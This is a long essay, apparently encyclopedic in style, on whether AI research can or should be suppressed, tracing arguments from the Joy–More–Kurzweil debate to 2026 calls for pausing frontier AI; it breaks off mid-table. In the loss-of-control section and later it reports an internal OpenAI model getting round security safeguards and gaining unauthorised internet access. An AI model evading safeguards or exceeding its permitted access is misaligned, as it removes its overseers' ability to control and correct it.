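# Could AI research be suppressed, and can a supporter of technology favour restricting it?

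## What is the argument against suppressing AI research, and where does it come from?

The argument against suppressing AI research is an older argument about technology in general, applied to AI. Its two claims are that restricting a promising technology is wrong by the standards of anyone who favours technological progress, and that restriction does not work because someone somewhere will carry on. Max More, a philosopher, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, made both claims in 2000 against the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted humanity to give up research on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules). Opponents of a halt to AI development have used much the same reasoning since 2023.

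Here, a technophile is someone who holds that technological progress is on the whole strongly good, and who presumes that people may pursue it. A restriction is any rule or agreement that slows, conditions or forbids work on a technology. Suppression is a restriction on creating the technology or the knowledge behind it, rather than on its uses. For example, a law against building engines would suppress cars, whereas a speed limit only restricts how people use them.

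### Joy's proposal and the replies

Joy (2000) published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine Wired while he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker. He argued that the three fields differed from earlier dangerous technologies mainly in their potential for self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered organism or a microscopic robot might copy itself without limit. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and secret information, whereas the new fields required mainly knowledge, and companies were developing them for profit in the open market. Joy concluded that a small group, or one person, might soon be able to cause destruction on a scale that only states could manage before.

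Joy first considered other solutions. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, could attack the living things they were meant to protect. He settled on relinquishment, his word for giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He knew this would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work in commercial laboratories, compromising some privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to report on their colleagues. But the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons, and Joy took that as evidence that a country could make itself safer by abstaining.

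Joy also insisted that he was not a Luddite. He had spent his career writing software and designing microprocessors, and he credited engineering with greatly improving human life. The debate that followed was therefore largely among people who liked technology.

Within weeks, More replied with *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), written for the Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Its two parts argue that relinquishment cannot work and that it is unethical. More argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised medical, material and military advantages. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so they had little hope of finding every company or hidden group working on something smaller.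 He thought the plan would still be unrealistic if it were imposed by force, and would also become frightening.

The ethical half of More's case rested largely on costs that he thought Joy had left out. Disease, hunger and ageing kill people every day, and the technologies Joy wanted to stop might prevent many of those deaths. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief costs little and disbelief risks an infinite loss. An argument of that shape works only if the precaution is cheap and actually protects. More did grant the conditional: if relinquishment could drastically cut the odds of extinction at little cost, it would be the rational and moral choice. He denied that it could. (He also denied that mere survival is an adequate value, a separate and more radical position.)

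More credited the point about feasibility to Kurzweil, who developed it that autumn in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). Kurzweil shared Joy's view of the dangers, and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, but disagreed about how much to give up. He accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, meaning a refusal to build particular dangerous designs, but rejected abandoning whole fields. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because a general trend towards smaller components was leading to it through a great many projects with different aims. If respectable researchers left such a field, work would continue underground, free of ethics and regulation, and the least responsible practitioners would have a monopoly on the expertise. He added that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies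 and nations".

Kurzweil found reassurance in computer viruses, which replicate themselves but had not destroyed computer networks, because defences had developed alongside them. He estimated that the damage was well under a thousandth of the benefit of computers. To the objection that these viruses rarely kill anyone, he answered that a lethal threat would bring a far stronger response. He may be right, but defenders against computer viruses survived many failures and learned from them. The example is therefore little evidence about a danger in which people might not survive the first serious failure.

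Michael Dertouzos, of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, raised a further objection, separate from the claims about values and effectiveness. He argued in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that people have been incapable of judging where technologies are headed, and so should not renounce one because of a chain of reasoning about the future. Kurzweil agreed that Joy was wrong but thought this scepticism shortsighted. People who doubt the danger and people who accept it can therefore both oppose a restriction, but evidence of danger ought to persuade only those who doubt it.

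### The two claims as premises

More and Kurzweil wrote polemics and did not number their steps. A fair reconstruction of the argument from values is this:

- V1. Technological progress has greatly improved human life, and much remaining suffering is of a kind that further progress could relieve.
- V2. People should therefore be free to pursue a technology unless there is a strong reason to stop them.
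- V3. Suppressing a whole field forgoes its benefits, and the people whom those benefits would have reached pay for it, some with their lives.
- V4. The dangers of the field do not outweigh that loss, since there are less costly ways to manage them, such as safer designs and better defences.
- V5. So a technophile should oppose suppressing the field.

The argument from effectiveness needs none of these premises:

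- E1. A powerful technology gives large economic, medical or military advantages to whoever has it.
- E2. Many independent companies, states and groups are able to develop it, and some of them will not agree to stop.
- E3. No authority can find and stop all of those who refuse, at least not at a price that a free society would accept.
- E4. So development continues somewhere, probably among the less scrupulous.
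- E5. So suppression does not prevent the danger.

The values argument depends mostly on V4. Joy could have accepted every step before it, and nearly did. The last step of the effectiveness argument is the weak one. Even if work continues somewhere, it may continue more slowly, and a restriction that only delays a danger may still be worth having if somebody uses the time well.

Either argument can succeed while the other fails. A government could quite easily forbid hospitals to use AI for reading X-rays, because hospitals are few, visible and licensed, but by a technophile's standards the ban would probably be a bad one. There could also be excellent reasons to keep the recipe for a dangerous virus secret, but no point in trying once thousands of people had copied it. A case for a ban therefore has to show separately that the ban is justified and that it can be enforced.

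In his Extropy Institute essay, More nevertheless tied the two together by arguing that partial relinquishment is worse than none, since it disarms responsible people and leaves the power with those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". If he was right, a restriction that fails raises the risk it was meant to lower, and so is wrong even for someone who cares only about safety.

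A little algebra shows how much hangs on this. Let $p_0$ be the chance of catastrophe if nobody holds back, $p_1$ the chance if only the responsible hold back, and $p_2$ the chance if everyone does. Let $q$ be the chance that a restriction becomes universal. Then the restriction lowers the risk only if

$$q\,p_2 + (1-q)\,p_1 < p_0.$$

More thought that $q$ was practically zero and that $p_1$ was larger than $p_0$, in which case the inequality fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 10 per cent if nobody holds back, 15 per cent if only responsible developers do, and 1 per cent if everyone does. The restriction then reduces the risk only if its chance of becoming universal exceeds 5/14, or about 36 per cent. If the 15 per cent were instead 8 per cent, because the remaining developers are slower or have fewer resources, the restriction would reduce the risk however unlikely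 universal agreement is, though the lost benefits in V3 would still count against it. The result therefore depends largely on whether partial restraint raises the risk or slightly lowers it, and More gave reasons for his answer but no measurement.

More intrusive policing makes a restriction more likely to hold, but also more offensive to people who value open inquiry. Kurzweil accepted regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance as part of the answer to dangerous technologies, which is a less libertarian position than one might expect from him.

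### From nanotechnology to AI

The argument came back in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called the proposal "a terrible idea" (Fortune, 2023), and More used the same words.

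More's 2023 case against a moratorium mostly repeated earlier arguments. *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023) summarises his argument that China and Russia would probably not comply and might use the interval to get ahead, and that a moratorium would delay medical research and work on extending life. More also made a new argument, that a pause would create a "hardware overhang" in which better chips would pile up and permit a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. He had also become more sceptical of the danger itself. In 2000 he had conceded that runaway AI needed continued attention, but now he stressed the long record of failed predictions of disaster and thought the threat from a single dominant superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) was greatly exaggerated. Reason (2023) argued, much as Dertouzos had, that the signatories' conditions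 for building powerful systems amounted to demanding nearly perfect foresight.

On the other side of the debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who has long warned about AI, declined to sign because the letter asked for too little. Writing in TIME, he granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he worried about what would happen once AI became smarter than people, and he wanted the work shut down. He and More had known each other since the 1990s, from a transhumanist mailing list, and were still debating the question online in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) records More's reply that everyone alive is already dying of ageing and that advanced AI might help. Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply.

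### How developers build a frontier model, and what could go wrong

For most of the past decade, the visible successes were in narrow AI, systems that do one thing, such as playing Go or recognising images. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that narrow systems were never the field's real goal, and cites OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to building artificial general intelligence. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

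Such a system is built around a model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection. After each prediction, a program measures the error and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Nobody writes the model's skills into it by hand. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Developers then train the model further on examples and on tasks with rewards, which turns it from a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out jobs on a computer. A training run is the computation that produces a model this way.

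Training an AI model takes a lot of computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six FLOP per weight for each piece of text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion pieces of text would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. One specialised chip sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would take about 475 years to do this, while 10,000 working together would take about 17 days. This is why frontier developers need large data centres, and why people who want to restrict AI so often start there. Answering a single question with the finished model takes a tiny fraction of that compute, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do it.

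People who call the technology dangerous usually mean misuse or loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person causes with a system that works as intended, such as by using it to design a pathogen or break into a power company's computers. Loss of control is when a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. Because training shapes behaviour only indirectly, developers cannot simply inspect a model's weights to learn what it will do in new circumstances. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* gives a modest example, reporting that OpenAI paused much of its training in September 2026 because an internal model had got round security safeguards and gained internet access it was not supposed to have. Many researchers worry more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors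 with less and less human involvement.

More's claim about disarming the responsible looks stronger when the danger is misuse than when it is loss of control. If the threat is a terrorist with an engineered virus, a careful laboratory that stops work may deprive everyone of a defence. If the threat is that a developer cannot control what it builds, a careful laboratory could itself cause the accident, and stopping its work removes that risk. Stopping may also leave the field to somebody more careless, so this does not refute More, but his argument about nanotechnology does not carry over to AI unchanged.

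### What people propose to restrict

"Stopping AI" can mean quite different things, depending on which activity a rule is aimed at.

| Target | What a rule would stop | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Sharing a method or a model's weights | Private work on the same method |
| Experiments | Research into new methods | Use of methods people already know |
| Training runs | Production of new models above some limit | Existing models and smaller runs |
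| Chips | Sale or unrecorded ownership of advanced hardware | Better methods on the hardware people already have |
| Deployment | Release of a finished model to customers | The developer's own use of it |
| Uses | Particular applications, such as control of weapons | All other applications |

Rules aimed at the first four of these targets can be forms of suppression. They also differ in strength. A rule may only slow the work, for instance by requiring tests or a waiting period. A pause stops the work but is meant to end, either on a set date or when stated conditions are met, whereas a ban has no planned end. A moratorium is a pause that a profession agrees on or a government sets.

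Many disputes become less stark once the speakers say which kind of restriction they mean. Cannon reports that More, who opposed the six-month pause on training, favoured some confidentiality about AI research, to keep bad actors from catching up, and opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems. Those are restrictions on publication and on use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop dangerous training runs and a narrow set of research. The paper calls restricting research "normally a bad idea", but includes it because better algorithms could make up for limits on hardware. It also acknowledges that controls on running existing models would have to be more invasive than controls on training new ones. Someone can therefore object to policing every computer that runs AI without objecting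 to a rule about the largest training runs, and can defend that rule without defending a ban on research papers.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

Heads of AI companies are now among those asking for restrictions. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for the US government to have the power to halt the development of advanced AI temporarily. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, which reported both essays, judged that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Both companies had by then delayed some of their own training. In September, Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, had already reported on a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.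 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The effectiveness argument relies heavily on that assumption. Opponents of restrictions also still raise the old objections. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. When the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training at a conference in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*.

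## What do pro-technology principles say about dangerous technology?

Joy, More and Kurzweil all liked technology, yet they reached three different conclusions about how much of it to give up. They disagreed partly about the facts, but people also favour technology for different reasons, and those reasons matter a great deal when someone suggests that a particular technology could kill everyone. Some people favour technology for what it does, such as curing diseases and growing more food. Others note that many past fears came to nothing and conclude that anything new deserves the benefit of the doubt. Still others think that discovery and invention are worth pursuing for their own sake, or that everyone has a right to pursue them whatever the results. Most technophiles hold some mixture of these views.

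### Technology as a means to good results

A person who values technology for its results can consistently support banning a technology that does more harm than good, because their reason for supporting technology doesn't apply to it. Someone can want asbestos removed from schools, for example, without opposing building materials in general. But they need evidence of the harm, because technology has done so much good that a mistaken ban can be disastrous.

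The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* summarises a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, as holding that technology is often great for humanity but that AI could be an exception. His main evidence for technology's benefits is life expectancy, which rose over the past century because of better food, sanitation and medicine, despite dips during two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward. He is therefore uneasy about slowing down even one sector, since sectors depend on one another, and he argues for exceptions only reluctantly.

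Technology often fixes problems that earlier technology caused, but Vitalik Buterin argues that this happens because people decide to make it happen. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to stop using the chemicals that were destroying it. Buterin cares about the direction of progress as well as its speed. He also thinks that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, which would make it worse than climate change, a pandemic or a nuclear war. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI, observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's essay combines ideas that people often think are in tension. Someone who judges technology by its results can favour speeding up one technology and slowing down another with little tension, because they value speed only when it leads to something good.

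Nielsen found it more painful to make an exception. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) describes a personal crisis that began in the later 2010s, when he came to doubt that working on AI was wise. He considered becoming an activist against it, and even taking his book about neural networks offline. His worry extends beyond AI. He asks whether people will ever discover "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks that people will probably find some if discovery continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

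Whether a discovery counts as a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else exists. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm one that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield is developed first. But some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against under any circumstances. Nielsen writes that if there were a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, then probably "the only protection is to suppress those branches of science and technology" that lead to it. He considers this example implausible, but takes self-copying nanomachines more seriously.

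So a self-described optimist can endorse suppression if no defence would work. Joy thought his three fields met that condition and Kurzweil thought they did not, which is a disagreement about facts. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs". If von Neumann was right, then even when no defence would work, suppressing a branch of science dangerous enough to worry about will usually mean losing much that is useful, and a technophile who cares about results has to take that loss into account.

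### A presumption learned from the record

Other technophiles think people are bad at predicting the effects of new technology and mostly err towards too much fear. They therefore permit new technology by default, rather than judging each invention from scratch, and ask anyone who wants a restriction to argue for it.

More turned this attitude into a procedure. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) grew out of a 2004 Extropy Institute conference held to criticise the precautionary principle. Under a strong version of that principle, people should take precautions against a threat even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity must bear the burden of proof. More's principle reverses the burden, which "belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". One reason is that restrictions also harm people. A rule that holds back an economy makes people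 poorer and so less healthy, and money spent on imaginary dangers cannot be spent fighting infections and famines that are already killing people.

*The Proactionary Principle* explains how the burden of proof for a restriction can be met. It allows restrictive measures only if the possible impact of an activity has "both significant probability and severity". If the activity also brings benefits, decision makers should discount the harm according to how feasible it is to adapt to it. People can adapt to a noisy machine or a declining trade but not to extinction, so the harm of extinction would not be discounted. Decision makers should also give irreversible effects priority over passing ones and set a time to review their decision. A pause with a date for reconsideration would fit the review requirement much better than a permanent ban.

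Other clauses count against a restriction on AI. Under them, people should deal with "known and proven threats" before hypothetical ones, immediate threats before distant ones, and more certain threats before less certain ones. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the danger from one is still hypothetical. The principle therefore doesn't settle what to do about a danger that is irreversible but uncertain, because the answer depends on which clause a reader stresses. More doubts the danger and can consistently oppose a moratorium, but somebody who thinks it much more probable could use the same text to support one.

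Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, calls a similar default "permissionless innovation". He argues that people should be free to experiment without asking first, and that society should deal with problems as they arise, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. An advocate of the proactionary approach interviewed in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* says precaution can act as a "side constraint" on innovation, provided that those who want to enforce it in a particular case carry the burden of proof. Neither formula specifies how much proof is enough. In other matters, the standard usually depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For example, sending someone to prison requires more evidence than charging a library fine.

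Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, describes how he acquired the presumption in favour of technology and then lost part of it. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle replied to predictions that the Earth was running out of resources. He grew up seeing history as a repeated battle between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. When anyone said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed that they either wanted cheap applause or secretly hoped to regulate the technology out of existence. Even in 2008 he thought this view had some basis, and he pointed to slow drug approval, where he believed caution had probably killed far more people than it saved.

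Yudkowsky first began to doubt his pro-technology view in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about nanotechnology. Other technophiles were saying that defence would be easy, and some talked about unassailable diamond walls. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attack had been beating defence since 1945. During this argument he noticed, apparently for the first time, that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. Until then he had behaved as though lives "could be lost, but not the Future."

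By Yudkowsky's account, he did not then go back over the conclusions he had drawn from his old assumption. Instead, he found a new reason for what he already planned to do, deciding that researchers had to develop AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He later recognised that mistake, and now argues for a ban. The memoir is evidence about one man's psychology, not about the dangers of AI, but it suggests that people can hold on to a presumption after the evidence for it is gone. Someone who already favours a ban could make the same error in the opposite direction.

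The record as a whole has the same weakness as Kurzweil's example of computer viruses, because it includes only harms that people survived and could correct. *The Proactionary Principle* recommends "learning by acting", which works only for such harms.

### Progress as an end, and inquiry as a right

More's reply to Joy went further than the procedure he published five years later. He wrote in the Extropy Institute essay that, like Nietzsche, he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". He quoted Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who asks how humanity can be overcome while cautious people ask how to preserve it. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, More added, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. For someone who valued only results such as health and wealth,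 better odds of survival would settle the matter.

But by "inadequate", More meant that survival is not enough, not that it is dispensable. His remark makes most sense as a refusal to accept permanent stagnation in exchange for somewhat better odds of survival. It would be much harder to defend as a reason to run a large risk of extinction, since extinction would also end the search for knowledge. Even in this, his most radical text, More left room for voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment of "inherently dangerous means where safer technological paths are available", though this exception is narrow and would bind only those who agreed to it.

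In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) combines all three outlooks and makes no exception for dangerous technology. He values technology for its results, such as vaccines against pandemics, the Green Revolution against starvation, and electric lighting against darkness. He relies on the historical record when he says that the precautionary principle would have prevented virtually all progress since people first used fire. He treats technology as an end in itself when he calls advancing it one of the most virtuous things people can do, and praises adventure, conquest and "leaps into the unknown". He writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and calls deaths that an AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder".

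A commentator in Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives that AI could end. If withholding a life-saving machine is murder, building a lethal one is hard to excuse. Andreessen does not weigh the lives AI could save against those it could end. He lists "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", as one of the names of a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation, and asserts that people will always be the masters of technology. He thus rejects the premise that AI might kill everyone, but offers little argument against it. If he accepted the premise, much of his manifesto would count against AI, because he also says that technology serves people and that his enemies wish for more suffering and death. His refusal to make an exception for AI therefore depends at least as much on his factual beliefs about its dangers as on his values.

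Some technophiles care more about freedom than about progress. They think people have a right to investigate and build without having to show that anyone will benefit. Most people who defend such rights accept that they do not extend to endangering others. A chemist's freedom of inquiry, for example, does not include testing nerve gas in a block of flats. The same limit would support a rule against an AI training run if it carried a real chance of killing bystanders who had never agreed to the risk. These technophiles can still reasonably dispute whether a prediction justifies stopping someone who has not yet harmed anybody, and whether the powers needed to enforce the rule would threaten freedom more than the technology would.

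Those two threats to freedom can call for different policies. Buterin asked people on three social-media platforms whether they would rather give someone a monopoly on a hypothetical technology too dangerous for everyone to have, or delay it by ten years. To his surprise, they overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever of three possible monopolists he named. Polls like this measure only the opinions of those who choose to answer, but they show that distrust of authority can lead a person to prefer a delay for everyone over a licence for a few.

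### Is an exception for AI inconsistent?

People who want to halt frontier AI often describe themselves as pro-technology with a single exception. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2026 that opponents of big changes have nearly always fit this description. Most had welcomed some earlier change, and could name a way in which the new one was unprecedented and a scenario in which it led to huge losses. According to Hanson, regions that blocked big changes did badly on average, so he needs concrete reasons to expect a particular change to be unusually bad compared with that record. He considers the reasons people usually give, such as AI's speed, greater intelligence and capacity to lie. He disputes some of them. For instance, he does not regard AI as an alien species, because developers make it out of human writing. He thinks the others do not set AI apart from earlier changes, most of which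 were also unprecedented in some way.

Even so, a supporter of technology can consistently believe that most alarms are false and that this one is real, just as a doctor who believes that most headaches are harmless can still send one patient for a scan. But Hanson is right that saying "this one is different" is almost no evidence, because people would say it whether or not it was true.

How strong is the record, then, as evidence about extinction? Suppose that people have raised $n$ alarms about extinction from a new technology and that none has come true. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that at the outset every possible failure rate was equally likely, puts the chance that the next alarm is true at

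$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The rule gives about 4.5 per cent after 20 false alarms and about 1 per cent after 100. It is crude, and someone who starts out firmly believing that such disasters are rare will get a smaller figure, but they should then defend that belief, because the false alarms alone do not establish it. There may also be fewer relevant cases than the argument suggests, because many of the famous mistaken fears were about jobs, morals or railway accidents. People looking back will also never find a case in which technology killed everyone, however dangerous it is.

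Whether technology's past record is reassuring about AI also depends on which changes count as comparable. Hanson groups AI with big social and technical changes in general. Buterin prefers a much smaller class, the arrival of new and more capable kinds of being, and his examples include the point at which humans surpassed monkeys, which went badly for the monkeys. Neither classification is simply correct, but a technophile who relies on the record should explain why the larger class is the better guide to a machine that might become more intelligent than its makers.

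Hanson's request for concrete reasons is fair, and Nielsen agrees that intuition is not enough. He points out that the physicists who warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb made specific claims about which materials could undergo fission and how a chain reaction would lead to an explosion. He sees three obstacles to doing the same for superintelligence. If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A sufficiently convincing warning would probably lead people to close off the route. And publishing a detailed route might help somebody to follow it. These obstacles explain why the evidence is thinner than one would like, but they cannot replace evidence, since the same excuse could be made for any vague alarm. More modest findings can help. The OpenAI model that got round its safeguards is concrete evidence about loss of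 control, though far short of evidence that AI would kill everyone.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, also objects to the single exception, arguing that an exception for AI would amount to halting technology itself. He notes that simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise economic growth tenfold or more. AI would then account for nearly all innovation and improvement in living standards. Barnett compares the exception to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too.

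Barnett's argument shows that the exception may be extremely expensive, but does not quite show that it halts technology. In an invented example, an economy grows by 2 per cent a year without advanced AI and by 20 per cent with it. AI then accounts for nine-tenths of the growth, but a country that stops before building it gives up only the faster growth and still grows by 2 per cent, much as it did before. A halt would shut off most progress only once the economy had come to depend on AI for it. The argument therefore gets stronger with time, and somebody who expects to need the exception has a reason to make it early. A supporter of technology who judges policies by their results can accept all of Barnett's economics and still want a pause, if the risk is large enough.

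### How far the replies reach

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, noticed that people who sincerely appreciate technology find it painful to be "superficially on the side of Luddism". (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that declining to build something is ordinary, because the world "barely pursues any technologies". Her example is a machine that sprays filth into its owner's eyes, which engineers could easily build but nobody does. She reasons that if a kind of AI would do its creators far more harm than good, it is at least as useless as that machine, and it would be no surprise if nobody built it. She adds that societies have held back technologies with real economic value, such as human cloning, out of concern for safety or ethics.

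This is a good answer to anyone who values technology for its results, since a ruinous machine has none worth having. It is less convincing to someone who relies on the presumption. Grace shows that exceptions are normal, but Hanson can accept that and still ask how anyone knows AI is one of them. Someone who cares about liberty will also see a large difference between declining to build something and forbidding others to build it. No country needs a law against the filth-spraying machine, because nobody wants to build it. But Grace acknowledges that developers may be mistaken about the danger, or may care more about success now than about later harm. In those cases somebody has to persuade or compel them to stop, and libertarians object to compulsion.

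Extinction is irreversible, and this bears most directly on the presumption. A country that wrongly blocks a useful machine can change its mind when it sees its neighbours prosper, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake of building a machine that killed everyone. But a restriction could also be permanent, and Hanson doubts that a committee with the power to maintain one would ever lift it. A delay is also irreversible for the people who die during it, as More has long stressed. Someone who counts only people now alive may see a choice between two sets of deaths, and will want to compare the numbers. Someone who also cares about the generations that would never exist has a reason to treat extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone living.

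Technophiles who value progress for its own sake will mostly accept the point about irreversibility, because human extinction ends human progress. But some of them do not think that progress has to be human. Hanson describes AIs as humanity's descendants, and thinks people should indulge them as they usually indulge descendants, even when they expect to lose conflicts with them. Barnett expects people and AIs to live together peacefully, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AIs turned violent. But he also compares a person who equates the end of humanity with the end of the world to a hunter-gatherer who thought the same about the end of the tribe. On this view, human extinction would be horrible but would not end everything valuable.

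People who would accept machines as humanity's successors still have a reason for caution, because it matters what those successors are like. A machine that killed everyone to make endless copies of some trivial object would not be continuing civilisation in any way that someone who values knowledge has reason to want. But the irreversibility of human extinction does not give them a reason to protect human survival no matter what must be sacrificed. Anyone who thinks that people alive today have a claim not to be replaced will have to argue for it on moral grounds, since no fact about technology settles it.

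The third reply is that under a halt to new frontier models, companies could keep using existing models and other research would continue. This matters to a technophile who judges policies by their results, because the exception would sacrifice fewer benefits. One reader answered Barnett that, even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5 per cent a year as engineers adapted the technology to robots and other uses. Barnett was sceptical. He replied that many proposals would restrict the supply of advanced chips, which robot makers also need, partly to produce training data in computer simulations. He conceded that robotics depends more on collecting data than on computing power, so such a restriction would slow it less than it would slow language models. The benefits lost through an exception therefore depend heavily on what the rule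 restricts.

A narrow rule is also easier to reconcile with the presumption, since *The Proactionary Principle* requires restrictions to be proportionate to the probable harm. But it does little for researchers whose work it forbids, because being allowed to use existing models is no substitute for doing the research. Grace remarks that working out how to create new minds from mathematics is a deep and interesting project that feels right to take part in.

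## Have societies stopped or delayed valuable technologies before?

A restriction that a supporter of technology could accept in principle is of little use if nobody can enforce it. More's main evidence that nobody can was the spread of nuclear weapons. That is only one case, and it turned out better than many people at the time had feared. There are other cases in medicine, biology and cryptography, and several of them are evidence against his view.

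### What is supposed to be inevitable

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave the most careful version of the idea that technology is inevitable, which he called the Technological Completion Conjecture. It states that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flying or curing an infection, rather than particular machines. Bostrom reasons that if people neglect the direct route to a capability, they will eventually reach it by an indirect one, or better instruments and wider knowledge will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

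The conjecture applies only if research efforts do not cease. A ban on a single field does not end those efforts, because scientists elsewhere keep working, and their results gradually make the banned technology easier to build. If the conjecture is true, only something close to a general halt to research would prevent a capability permanently. But Bostrom also explains how it could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that even endless effort never produced it, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, for example because a ban on it lasted forever.

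The conjecture also gives no dates, which is easy to forget. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance $h$ that somebody develops a certain technology. The chance that it exists after $t$ years is then

$$1-(1-h)^t,$$

which approaches certainty for any $h$ above zero. With $h$ at 10 per cent, the odds pass one half after about 7 years. If a restriction cuts $h$ to 1 per cent, that takes about 69 years. The technology is "inevitable" in both cases, but most people alive at the start would care a great deal which of the two they lived in. (Bostrom's own reasoning suggests that $h$ would creep upwards as general knowledge grew, so 69 years is probably too generous.)

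Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, argues in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now, and that bans "only delay the inevitable". A reply on the blog of the Cosmos Institute, an organisation concerned with AI and philosophy, describes this belief as closer to faith than to law, and says that people have steered technology before. Both sides, then, accept that bans can at least delay a technology. Past cases can show how long restrictions delayed a technology and how easily people evaded them, but no finite record can disprove the claim that a technology will be developed eventually.

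Supporters of technology often supply evidence that restrictions work. Yudkowsky's complaint that slow drug approval has killed people makes sense only if regulators keep drugs off the market. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, which argues for a halt to superintelligence, makes the same complaint about drugs, and blames regulation for high housing costs and the decline of nuclear power in the United States. It concludes that societies can impede technologies, and often impede the wrong ones. A critic can hardly say both that a restriction deprives millions of people of a benefit and that it has no effect, unless it stops only scrupulous people, as More feared.

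### Eight attempts at restriction

| Case | What people tried to control | Who got round it | What it cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms | Nobody, as far as is known; one laboratory broke the later rules | Up to two years' delay to some research, then expensive precautions | US guidelines replaced the halt in 1976 |
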